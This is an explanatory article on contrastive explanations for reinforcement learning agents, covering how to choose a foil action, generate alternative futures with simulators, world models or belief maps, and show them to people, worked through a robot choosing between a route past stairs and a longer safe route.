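# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's action by comparing its alternative futures

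## Why an agent's action is explained by what it leads to

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated street or a real kitchen, and receives a numerical reward that is higher for better results. It adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars. Many people who meet these systems did not build them, and when a robot turns left when they expected it to turn right, they want to know why.

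A reinforcement learning agent usually takes an action because of future rewards, which may arrive many steps later. A natural way to explain the action is therefore to work out what would follow from it and from the alternative, and show the person the difference. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers in the wider field by whether they try to explain an agent's whole policy, a particular stretch of its behaviour, or one action in one situation. Comparing futures is a way of explaining one action.

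### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step the agent is in a state, which for a robot might be its position and the objects around it. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each state, and it is now usually a neural network.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the notation of the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from step t onwards is

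Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

so the first reward counts in full. With γ at 0, only the next reward would matter. With γ at 1, a goal would be worth the same however long the agent took to reach it.

The Q-value of an action is the average return that follows if the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. An agent with good Q-values can act using them alone, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

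A model-free agent learns Q-values, or the policy itself, directly from experience, without learning to predict the next state. Q-learning, the classic method, updates the Q-value of each action after it is taken, moving it towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and uses it to plan or to practise. DreamerV4, for example, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded play in the video game Minecraft. The model was accurate enough for the agent to improve its policy by practising only inside it.

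A world model or a simulator can produce rollouts. A rollout is a simulated run that starts from a given state, takes a first action, then follows the policy and records the states and rewards. The average return over many rollouts that begin with the same state and action estimates that action's Q-value.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two routes to its goal. The short route reaches the goal on step 3 but passes a flight of stairs on step 2, where the robot has a 20% chance of falling. The long route has no stairs and reaches the goal on step 5. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, falling gives −10 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

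| Route | What happens | Chance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fall on step 2 | 20% | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
| Short | Goal on step 3 | 80% | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 |
| Long | Goal on step 5 | 100% | 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 |

The short route is worth 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 8.1 = 4.68 and the long one is worth 6.56, so the robot takes the long route.

### What the Q-value leaves out

A person who watches the robot set off the long way round may ask why. "Because 6.56 is more than 4.68" is correct but nearly useless. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) discusses almost the same case, with a robot that avoids stairs, and points out that a user can do little with knowing that one action has the higher expected utility. The paper traces the problem to the Q-value, which sums up all the agent's future experience in a single number because the agent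 needs nothing more to choose an action.

That sum does not show which outcomes produced it. No run of the short route returns 4.68. Four runs in five return 8.1, which beats the long route, and one in five returns −9. A corridor with no stairs and a certain reward of 5.2 on step 2 would also have a value of 4.68. Someone who knows only the Q-value therefore cannot tell a dangerous route from a safe one with a small reward, or whether a gate across the stairs would help.

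*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) gives a short proof that, in general, one cannot work out from a Q-value the future behind it. In the proof, an agent starts at a fork, and each branch leads to a second choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, with no discounting. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the value at the start does not determine which of the two paths the agent will follow.

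The proof relies on a tie between two equally good policies, but the problem extends beyond ties between actions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze with a single reward at the goal, where the value of a position depends only on its distance from the goal. The Q-values there show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant positions the move leads to.

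The same paper also shows that what Yau and colleagues ruled out for traditional Q-learning is possible for some agents with several goals. An agent with Q-values for many goals in the same world has one for each goal and action, and each narrows down what the next state can be. Letcher and colleagues hold these Q-values fixed and adjust a candidate world model until it agrees with them. In a grid world of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the world almost perfectly when each move always had the same result. A windy version took four goals, and a version with teleporting took 20.

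The guarantee does not apply to the robot at the junction, because when outcomes depend on chance, there must be at least as many goals as states, and the robot has only one goal. Its Q-value for the short route is equally consistent with a 20% risk of falling if the goal is reached on step 3 and a 24% risk if it is reached on step 2.

### Highlighting what the agent saw

Explainable AI developed largely around classifiers, programs that make one decision about one input. The standard tool for explaining a classifier is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map that highlights the influential regions. Researchers have also applied feature attribution to agents' policy networks.

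In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the AAAI conference of 2026, Baier, Keane and colleagues object that attribution may reveal which features influenced an action, but does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent will deal with what happens next. If a saliency map of the robot's camera image highlights the stairs, the person learns that the stairs mattered, but not whether the robot might fall down them, cannot climb them, or has a reward for keeping clear of them. Yau and colleagues made much the same objection in 2020, and supported it with an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to what somebody intended.

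Attribution can also cover an action's consequences, which narrows the objection to it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses Shapley values, a method for dividing credit fairly among contributors, to score how each observed feature influences an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. But the result is still a score per feature. It could show the person how much the stairs matter to the expected outcome, but not the two routes and what happens along each.

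There is also some evidence that people can use saliency maps alongside another kind of explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. They used saliency maps and bars showing which types of reward the agent predicted. Only the two together raised understanding significantly above the control group's; the bars alone did not, although they concern the future.

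### Why this and not that

To decide what an explanation about consequences should look like, many researchers start from Miller (2018), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Its first finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the other thing unsaid. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. Miller uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, "fact" for the event that happened and "foil" for the event that did not. For an agent, the fact is the action it took and the foil is the alternative that somebody compares it with.

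Whether an answer is useful depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, recall the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and famously replied that the money is there. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. An explanation of the robot's action can miss the point in the same way. "Because the goal is worth 10" explains why the robot took the long route rather than standing still. A person who expected it to take the short route needs to hear about the stairs instead, because both routes lead to the same goal.

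Contrast also makes explaining easier. Miller reports Lipton's argument that an explainer need only cite what differs between the fact and the foil, and can leave out the other causes or not even know them. The robot's two routes share a goal and its reward, so the explanation need only mention the two extra steps on one route and the possible fall on the other. Two complete explanations side by side would still leave the person to find the difference. Miller also concludes that people get less from probabilities than from causes, which suggests that the robot's explanation should mention the stairs before the 20% probability.

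Miller cites two philosophers, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who disagree that all why-questions are contrastive. They hold that some have no hidden foil, because a curious person may just want to know how a fact came about. Studies of what users ask have also produced different results. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports 168 questions from people who were looking at plans made by a computer, of which 151 (89.9%) were contrastive why-questions about particular decisions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos and read short reports of household robots at work. The largest group of questions (21.4%) concerned simple details of how the robot did the task. When the participants rated how important each question was, why-questions came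 second from last. Questions about what the robot would do in hypothetical situations and how it made sure that it acted correctly were rated highest.

The settings may account for much of this. A plan is a list of decisions that people can ask about, while a half-minute video of a robot folding clothes contains little that would surprise them. According to Miller, people ask "why this and not that?" mainly when something unexpected happens, so the video should prompt few such questions. Neither study tested this explanation. Still, the robot data are a reason not to treat the contrastive question as the only one worth answering. They are weaker evidence against comparing futures, because answering "what would you do if the stairs were wet?" also requires simulating a future.

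To explain the robot's turn, a person or program has to choose the foil, generate the future that follows from each action, and find the difference that matters. It may help to ask what change in the world, such as a gate across the stairs, would have reversed the choice. The next steps are to put the answer into plain words, check that it is true of this particular agent, and test whether it helps people without AI training understand the agent better.

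## Choosing the alternative to compare with

A person who asks why the robot took the long route usually has the short one in mind, so the short route serves as the alternative, or foil. But people also look through recordings without a particular question, or ask only "why did it do that?", and then a program has to pick the foil. It can use the agent's second-best action, its worst action, or a whole alternative policy. If the robot took the long route to avoid stairs, a poor choice of foil can leave the stairs out of the explanation.

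### Second-best, worst, or the user's own

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present COViz, a method that shows an agent's actual future beside an alternative one. They compare the agent's chosen action with its second-best action, assuming that this is the most likely alternative and often the most informative contrast for non-expert users. COViz could also use the worst action or one the user selects, but they left both options for later work.

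The assumption fails at the junction if the robot can also wait for a step. Waiting and then taking the long route is worth 0.9 × 6.56 = 5.90, which is more than the short route's 4.68. Waiting is then the second-best action, so the person would see the same trip starting one step late. If an agent can pause or make small adjustments, its second-best action is likely to be nearly the same as its best.

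The worst action gives a starker contrast, but it may be one that nobody expected the agent to take. For example, a self-driving car's worst action might be to accelerate into the vehicle in front, and showing a passenger that crash would not explain why the car stayed in its lane.

Letting the user name the foil avoids both problems, provided that the program can understand the request. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn typed questions into foils for an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. A user can ask for a particular pump voltage over some period, or for a completely different controller, in which case one language model writes the code and another checks it. A user can also ask for a manner of acting, such as "more conservative". The program then smooths the agent's own sequence of actions:

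newₜ = newₜ₋₁ + α(oldₜ − newₜ₋₁)

With α at 0.3, each pump setting moves only 30% of the way towards the agent's original choice at each step, which makes the behaviour more cautious. With α above 1, the setting moves past that choice, which makes the behaviour more aggressive.

In one example, the water level in a tank at first moved away from its target, and the researchers asked for the opposite behaviour. The simulated alternative corrected that tank at once but worsened the same fault in another tank, and overall control got worse. The system matched up to 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation. The researchers produced these questions themselves, so the score is weaker evidence of how well the system would handle real users' wording.

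A program can also search for a foil. Saulières lists methods that do this with evolutionary algorithms or dynamic programming. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest change to a sequence of actions, such as a patient's insulin doses, that would have earned a higher return. The method can require some doses to follow a clinical prescription while it varies the rest. It suits a doctor who wants to know what would have worked better, but it cannot show why the agent's choice was right, because it accepts only foils that earn a higher return.

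### How COViz builds a pair of futures

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on a simulated highway, where the agent drives a car and can speed up, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or do nothing. The method works as follows:

1. The agent drives under its usual policy. At every state, the program looks up the agent's preferred action and the foil.
2. The program forces the foil action, then lets the policy choose all later actions until the alternative run is k steps long. It stores the states along the way.
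3. It restores the simulator to the state before the forced action. The agent takes its preferred action and moves on to the next state, where the program repeats the process.
4. After the last run, the program pairs each alternative run with what the agent really did from the same state.
5. To make a short summary, it ranks the pairs and shows those at the top.

The ranking compares the two states in which the runs end:

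Im(sᵢ) = | V(sᵢ₊ₖ, fact) − V(sᵢ₊ₖ, foil) |

Here V is the value of a state, the return the agent expects from that state onwards. A large difference means that changing a single action left the agent much better or worse off k steps later.

In their user studies, Amitai and colleagues set k to 7, simulated 200 runs of each agent, used the second-best action as the foil and showed four pairs of trajectories per agent. No two trajectories in a summary could share more than five states. They chose k to suit the highway, since a run must be long enough for the action's consequences to appear but short enough that later events don't obscure them. The extra computation is modest. An 80-step drive needs 560 more simulated steps, all of which the program can run in advance.

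The ranking can miss important differences because V counts only future rewards. A run that has ended has none left, whether the robot reached the goal or fell down the stairs. If both runs end within k steps, the formula gives a difference of 0, even if the robot fell in only one of them. COViz would still have both runs stored for a person who asked about that moment, but the ranking would not select them.

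### One forced step is often not enough

Suppose the user names the short route and COViz makes the robot take its first step along it. The robot then follows its own policy. Turning back takes one step and leads to the long route, so it is worth 0.9 × 6.56 = 5.90. Continuing past the stairs, which are now one step nearer, is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.20. The robot turns back because that is worth more.

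The user sees the robot take one step, reverse, and reach the goal on step 7 instead of step 5. The stairs never appear. This accurately shows what the robot would do after one wrong step, but the user asked about the short route and could easily conclude that the route's only fault is wasting two steps.

The Q-value has the same limitation, because it also changes only one action. For a robot that can turn back, the Q-value of the first step onto the short route is 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31. Staying on that route to the end has a value of 4.68.

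Amitai and colleagues encountered this problem in their highway environment. When they picked states with a large gap between Q-values, their agents tended to return to the original path after the forced action, so the two trajectories looked almost identical. Partly for this reason, they ranked by the trajectories' last states instead, which favours moments when one action has lasting effects. This ranking doesn't help a user who asks about a moment when the agent can easily recover. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work.

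### Making the deviation last

The simplest remedy is to let the agent resume control later. In their examples, Kim and colleagues apply the foil for 200 seconds, or ten decisions, before returning control. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) lets the user suggest a complete path, which the simulated agent follows as given. Either method would take the robot to the stairs. But a fixed path cannot respond to what the agent finds on the way, which matters in that paper's example, where the agent searches for a target whose position is unknown at the start.

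van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had already proposed a more flexible approach, which turns the user's question into a foil policy. Their example is an agent crossing a grid with traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, when it could go right until it meets a wall and then up. The method adds a second set of Q-values, which stand for the user's suggestion, to those that the agent has learned:

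Q_foil(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

The agent then picks actions from Q_foil in its usual way. To obtain Q_user, the program runs simulations and pays a bonus whenever the agent does what the question describes. The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the state where the question arose, according to the weight

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

The setting σ determines how long the deviation lasts. The bonus falls to 37% of its full size at a distance of σ and to almost nothing at 3σ. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's own behaviour.

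At the junction, the robot will step onto the short route only if the bonus exceeds 1.25, the gap between 6.56 and 5.31. One step along, it will keep going only if the bonus exceeds 0.70, the gap between 5.90 and 5.20. With a full bonus of 1.30 and distance measured in steps, the result depends on σ:

| Robot's position | Bonus needed | Bonus if σ = 1 | Bonus if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | more than 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
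| One step along the short route | more than 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.01 |

The robot still turns back when σ is 1, but when σ is 2 it goes on to the stairs, and the user sees the risk of a fall. The robot needs no bonus past the stairs because the goal is one step away.

The table assumes that Q_user looks no further ahead than the next bonus. Van der Waa and colleagues also allow it to look further, so that the agent can take another action first if that lets it follow the suggestion more fully later. They prefer this to plain forcing because the agent still chooses in its usual way, which shows how it would behave if it tried to do what the user had in mind.

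But their formula for the size of the bonus needs a correction. It multiplies the weight by the difference in immediate reward, the foil action's minus that of the agent's own action. At the junction both rewards are 0, so there would be no bonus and the robot would never leave the long route. If the foil action earns less immediately, the bonus would become a penalty. The bonus has to cover the gap in Q-values, as the 1.30 does here.

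Forcing several deviations in a row does not guarantee a lasting one either. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) use a method called Deviate and Continue to help people understand a reward function that a program has learned from human behaviour. For three steps, the method redraws the agent's action until the resulting state differs from the original run's state at the same step. After that, the policy runs freely. This rule would not keep the robot on the short route, because stepping back to the junction also counts as a deviation when the original run is already two steps along the long route.

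### Borrowing the foil from another agent

A deviation can also last several steps because a different agent chooses the actions. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, compare two agents by running one and checking at each state what the other would do. Where they disagree, the second agent chooses the actions for a few steps, five in the video game Frogger and ten in highway driving, before the program returns to the state where they disagreed. The two agents then swap roles, because the leading agent determines which states come up. COViz adapts this method to a single agent. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also runs both policies for a set number of steps from each disagreement.

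A second robot with a discount factor of 0.7 could supply the foil at the junction. It discounts later rewards more heavily, so it values the short route at 2.52 and the long one at 2.40. It would not turn back after one step along the short route, so a person watching the two robots side by side would see the stairs. The comparison also shows that putting more weight on arriving early would make the short route attractive. But somebody has to train or find a suitable second agent, and it may also differ from the first in other ways. The method is better suited to choosing between two agents than to answering a question about one.

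### Which moments deserve an explanation

An agent may make thousands of decisions in a run, and few people will ask about each one, so some programs select which decisions to show them. These programs often use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state, or between the highest and second-highest. Both gaps measure how much expected return the agent loses if it takes one worse action and then goes back to its policy, so they miss decisions that matter only if the agent keeps departing from it. They also depend on the agent's own estimates. Amitai and Amir give the example of two agents that disagree about whether to overtake on the left or the right. Each may rate the other's choice as poor, even though the two cars end up in the same place a few steps later.

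*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) measures the importance of a moment directly, by simulating what happens if the agent takes n random actions in a row. The moment's criticality is the average return lost as a result. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, one random action usually didn't matter much, but 16 in a row usually did. How critical a moment is therefore depends on how long the deviation lasts. At the junction, one wrong step lowers the robot's return by 1.25, while staying on the short route lowers it by 1.88.

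These simulations are too slow to run while an agent is working, so Grushin and colleagues also tested quick substitutes, such as the gap between Q-values. The substitutes were noisy, and one of them scored some important moments in the table-tennis game Pong too low. They still helped estimate how many random actions the agent could take before losing more than a set amount. For one Beamrider agent, the 5% of moments with the least room for error contained 47% of its losses.

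*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) selects whole runs. It multiplies the Q-value gap in each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and averages the result over the run. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five highest-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by the Q-value gap alone gave runs with an average reward of 117 that all lasted until the 1,000-step limit.

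The program then generates alternatives from the best of the top runs. At each state it forces an action other than the agent's original one and lets the policy continue. All the alternatives to the chosen LunarLander run earned less than the original. This supports the claim that the run was good, but the program had picked it for its good outcome, so it was likely to beat its alternatives. Like COViz, the method also forces only one action at a time. Clifford F and colleagues found that ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, because nearly all its runs are of similar quality. They suggest generating alternatives only from the few most critical states in a run.

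Critical states may not make the best explanations. Wehner and colleagues scored possible explanations on six qualities, including the importance of the starting state, the size of the difference in reward and the shortness of the runs. They tried 30 ways of weighting these qualities and tested how much a neural network, standing in for a person, learned from the resulting explanations. In three of four comparisons, the least informative explanations came from weightings that heavily emphasized important states. This is weak evidence against choosing moments by importance alone, because the study tried few weightings and had no human participants.

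Selecting from recordings is also limited because they contain only what the agent normally does. If a robot always takes the long route, no recording shows it using the stairs. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore guide the agent into unfamiliar situations. They pause it at a random point, let a separate exploration policy steer it for a fixed number of steps, then give control back to the agent and record what it does. The agent gets to these situations through ordinary moves, so it could really reach every one of them.

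They tested this with an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid and usually failed from another. Participants watched ten videos, then tried to pick the agent's behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three options, so guessing would give 33.3%. Those who had seen the agent in varied situations scored 36.4%, compared with 14.6% for those shown critical states and 4% for those shown randomly chosen runs. The last two groups had only seen the agent start from its familiar room, and apparently expected it to do equally well elsewhere. Each group had only ten people, and the groups did not differ significantly on a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed. The result suggests that a selection of typical successes can mislead people, but not that the varied videos taught them much, since 36.4% is barely better than guessing.

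In some cases no single moment is the right thing to explain. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of all requests. Each choice might be reasonable, and only the pattern is strange. They propose explaining behaviours, which they define as tendencies to act in a certain way that recur across many runs, can be strong or weak, and apply only in some situations. A user specifies a behaviour as a function m(π) that gives a number for any policy π. To ask why an agent prefers one action to another in a situation o, the user could write

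m(π) = π(fact | o) − π(foil | o)

where each term is the probability that the agent takes that action. Averaged over many junctions with stairs, this would show how consistently the robot prefers the long way round.

The measure leaves out the consequences of the actions by design, so it needs no rollouts, and researchers can calculate how each part of the policy network affects it. That could help a developer find the training experiences that produced a habit. A passenger who wants to know what the habit achieves would still need to see some possible futures.

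Defining the measure can also be difficult. If a user describes overtaking as pulling out 20 metres behind another car, a policy that pulls out at 10 metres may not seem to overtake. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing explanation methods could work with such measures, but have not yet implemented any of them.

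## Generating the futures

Once a program has a foil, it has to work out what would have followed. No recording of the run contains that future, because the agent did something else. The program can use a simulator, the agent's learned world model, or a record of expected future states built up during training. These sources can give different futures for the same action.

### Resetting a simulator

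The most direct way to generate the futures is to run the simulator in which the agent trained. COViz, for example, runs both the foil and the agent's own action from the same saved state of its simulated highway. An exact simulator is exact even for foils that the agent would never try.

The program must save and restore the simulator's complete state. This is easy in most video games, but a robot in somebody's kitchen has no exact simulator. Errors in an approximate simulator carry over into the explanation. If the simulated stairs are drier than the real ones, the short route will look safer than it is. Yau and colleagues note that mismatches between training and later use are especially common when other agents are involved, because their behaviour can change.

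Even an exact simulator can fail to explain a choice, because it shows what would happen now, while the agent's Q-values come from what happened in training. Suppose someone fits the stairs with a ramp after training, so that the robot can no longer fall. Every simulated run of the short route now returns 8.1, which is more than the long route's 6.56. The robot's choice of the long route then looks senseless, because the simulation doesn't show the falls that led to it.

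### Predicting with a learned world model

A model-based agent already has an approximate simulator of its own. A well-known example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, applied to more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. Camera images contain many details that don't matter for the task, so DreamerV3 predicts the future in a compressed form. Its world model has four main parts:

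- The encoder turns the current image into a short code, zₜ.
- The sequence model keeps a running summary of the past, hₜ, which it updates from the previous summary, code and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The dynamics predictor estimates the current code from hₜ alone, without seeing the image.
- The decoder turns hₜ and zₜ back into an image.

Two further predictors estimate the reward and whether the run continues. To imagine what follows from a foil, a program can use these parts as follows:

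1. The encoder and the sequence model process the real images up to the moment of the decision.
2. The program enters the foil instead of the agent's action, and the sequence model updates its summary.
3. The dynamics predictor gives probabilities for the next code, and the program draws one at random.
4. The agent's policy, which works from summaries and codes rather than images, picks the next action. The program then repeats the prediction for as many steps as it needs.
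5. The decoder turns the codes into pictures for a person to look at.

DreamerV3, given five real images and a list of actions, predicted the next 45 frames of video of a maze and of a four-legged robot. In training, it simulates only 16 steps at a time, and a separate network estimates the return beyond them. When it acts, it chooses directly from its policy without simulating any futures, so a rollout from its world model predicts what would follow an action but doesn't show how the agent chose it.

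Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use DreamerV3 to explain an agent's actions. Its world model predicts the state that would have followed if the agent had taken the action the user wanted. They consider this insufficient because the user already knows or can guess that state. They therefore add a reverse world model to find out what the situation should have been for the agent to choose that action.

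### How errors build up

Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so small errors can grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes how fast. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the model multiplies any error already in its input by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

If L is 1.2, this comes to 7.4 times the one-step error after 5 steps and 87 times after 16. If L is below 1, old errors shrink and the total stays bounded.

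*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth in four kinds of world model, including DreamerV3's. Each model received 10 real steps and then predicted the next 90. One was accurate at first, but its errors grew exponentially. The other three deteriorated less, possibly because their predictions gradually came to reflect general patterns in the environment rather than the particular run. Such predictions would be stable but would make poor explanations, since they would show little about the effects of the action that started them.

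In 10 of the 11 tasks, DreamerV3's model had larger errors than a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But Li and colleagues trained all the models on randomly collected runs and gave them exact positions and speeds instead of images, so the result may not hold for DreamerV3 in ordinary use.

Shorter rollouts limit the growth of errors but can end too early. A one-step rollout from the junction would stop before the stairs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that long rollouts are especially unreliable when objects touch, when the future can branch, and when a small change has an abrupt effect. All three conditions apply to a robot falling down stairs.

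### Foils lead to unfamiliar states

Explanations are especially hard for world models because a foil is usually something that the agent doesn't do. Once the robot has learned to take the long route, it collects little new experience of the stairs, so its world model is likely to be weakest on the route that the user asks about. Singh and colleagues warn that world models tend to forget aspects of the environment's behavior that don't matter to the policy.

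In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents with world models to play Pong, then stopped training the models. The imagined games looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions, but all five models made visible errors when the actions came from a different policy trained in the real game. For example, the ball disappeared in DreamerV3's imagined game.

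They then trained new policies entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and the other four fell by 29 to 40 points. The new DreamerV3 policies did worse than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games. This is a harsher test than simulating one foil, because a policy that trains inside a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The disappearing ball is more directly relevant, since a foil also takes the model away from the agent's usual behaviour.

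Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may only need to be accurate near what the current policy does, because it keeps learning from new experience as the policy changes. Their tests partly supported this. They also improved four of the five models by giving more weight in training to the part of the image that contained the ball. A new policy trained inside DreamerV3's model then scored −13.4 instead of −19.2, which is still poor. The method requires someone to know in advance which objects matter.

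A world model's predictions can also depend too little on the action. One of the five Pong models failed to respond properly to the player's moves. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) tests for this by running different actions from the same state in a simulator and comparing the results with a world model's predictions. On the transitions where changing the action had the most visible effect, the model's predictions changed much less than the simulator's outcomes. The predictions changed far more when the researchers altered the starting state instead, so the model could respond to changes but made little use of the action. In an explanation, this fault would make the fact and the foil look alike, and the user could wrongly conclude that the choice hardly mattered.

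Some of a world model's errors can be predicted. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and found that its generated videos could look smooth while departing from what would really happen. They attribute these errors to gaps in the training data, and developed three signals that accurately predicted where the model would fail. Another common check is to train several models and see whether their predictions match. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a model's reported confidence may be wrong, especially for states and actions with little training data, and foils tend to lead to these.

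World models have improved since DreamerV3. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, reports that earlier models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments. It also reports that Dreamer 4, the agent that learned from recorded Minecraft play, can simulate such interactions in real time. A better model will make fewer errors along familiar routes, but it still needs experience of the stairs, or of something similar, to predict what happens there.

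### Keeping a record during training

Yau and colleagues' method builds a "belief map" for each state and action while the agent learns its Q-values, so it doesn't need to simulate the future. The map records how often the agent can expect to visit every other state and take each action there, with later visits discounted like later rewards.

In Q-learning, the agent updates a Q-value after each step:

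Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a\* is the action with the highest Q-value there, and α sets the size of the update. The belief map H follows the same rule, with the reward replaced by a marker for the current state and action:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

The marker 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

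A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b)

The sum covers every state x and action b, and R is the reward for taking that action in that state. Yau and colleagues prove that the equation holds throughout training if the agent stores its Q-values in a table, Q and H both start at zero, and the state and action completely determine the reward. The proof works one update at a time. Both sides of the equation are zero at the start, and if the equation holds before an update, multiplying the update of H by the rewards gives exactly the update of Q, so the equation still holds afterwards.

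At the junction, the reward also depends on whether the robot falls. In such cases, the map needs separate entries for the possible outcomes. After enough training, and with each outcome counted on the step when its reward arrives, the two routes have these entries:

| Outcome | Reward | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | −10 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0 |
| Goal | +10 | 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 |
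| Q-value | | 4.68 | 6.56 |

The map shows falls and arrivals separately, while the Q-value combines them. But the map doesn't show the order of events, and it adds all the possible futures together. In a game where an agent drives a taxi, the map initially showed several possible routes on top of one another, and they merged into a single route only as the taxi got closer to its goal.

Yau and colleagues compared two agents in a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player draws cards and loses if the total exceeds 21. One agent was well trained, and the other had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. In their example, the dealer shows a 5, and the player has a total of 7 and considers drawing another card. The second agent's map predicted more losses from going over 21 than its forward simulations did, which explains why it stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation alone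 could show that this caution was unnecessary, but not what caused it.

The map can differ from a simulation even when the agent has learned well. In Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, simulations that start from the same state are identical. But the agent received only rough positions and speeds, sorted into 162 combinations. Each combination covers many exact states with different futures, so the map was more spread out than any single simulated run.

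The method has to run alongside training, and its map needs much more memory than the Q-values. With 162 states and two actions, Cartpole has 324 Q-values but 324 × 324 = 104,976 map entries. Larger tasks require a neural network to estimate the map. Networks start from random values, so the guarantee no longer holds, although Yau and colleagues still found the results informative. They suggest recording concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of every state.

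### How many rollouts to show

A belief map averages over possible outcomes, but a rollout from a simulator or a world model shows only one of them. At the junction, a single rollout of the short route has an 80% chance of arriving safely with a return of 8.1, which is higher than the long route's 6.56. A user who sees those two futures would reasonably conclude that the robot made a mistake in rejecting the short route.

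The chance of seeing at least one fall in n rollouts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Thirteen rollouts give 94.5% and 14 give 95.6%, so the program needs 14 for a 95% chance. If the robot fell only 1% of the time, it would need 299.

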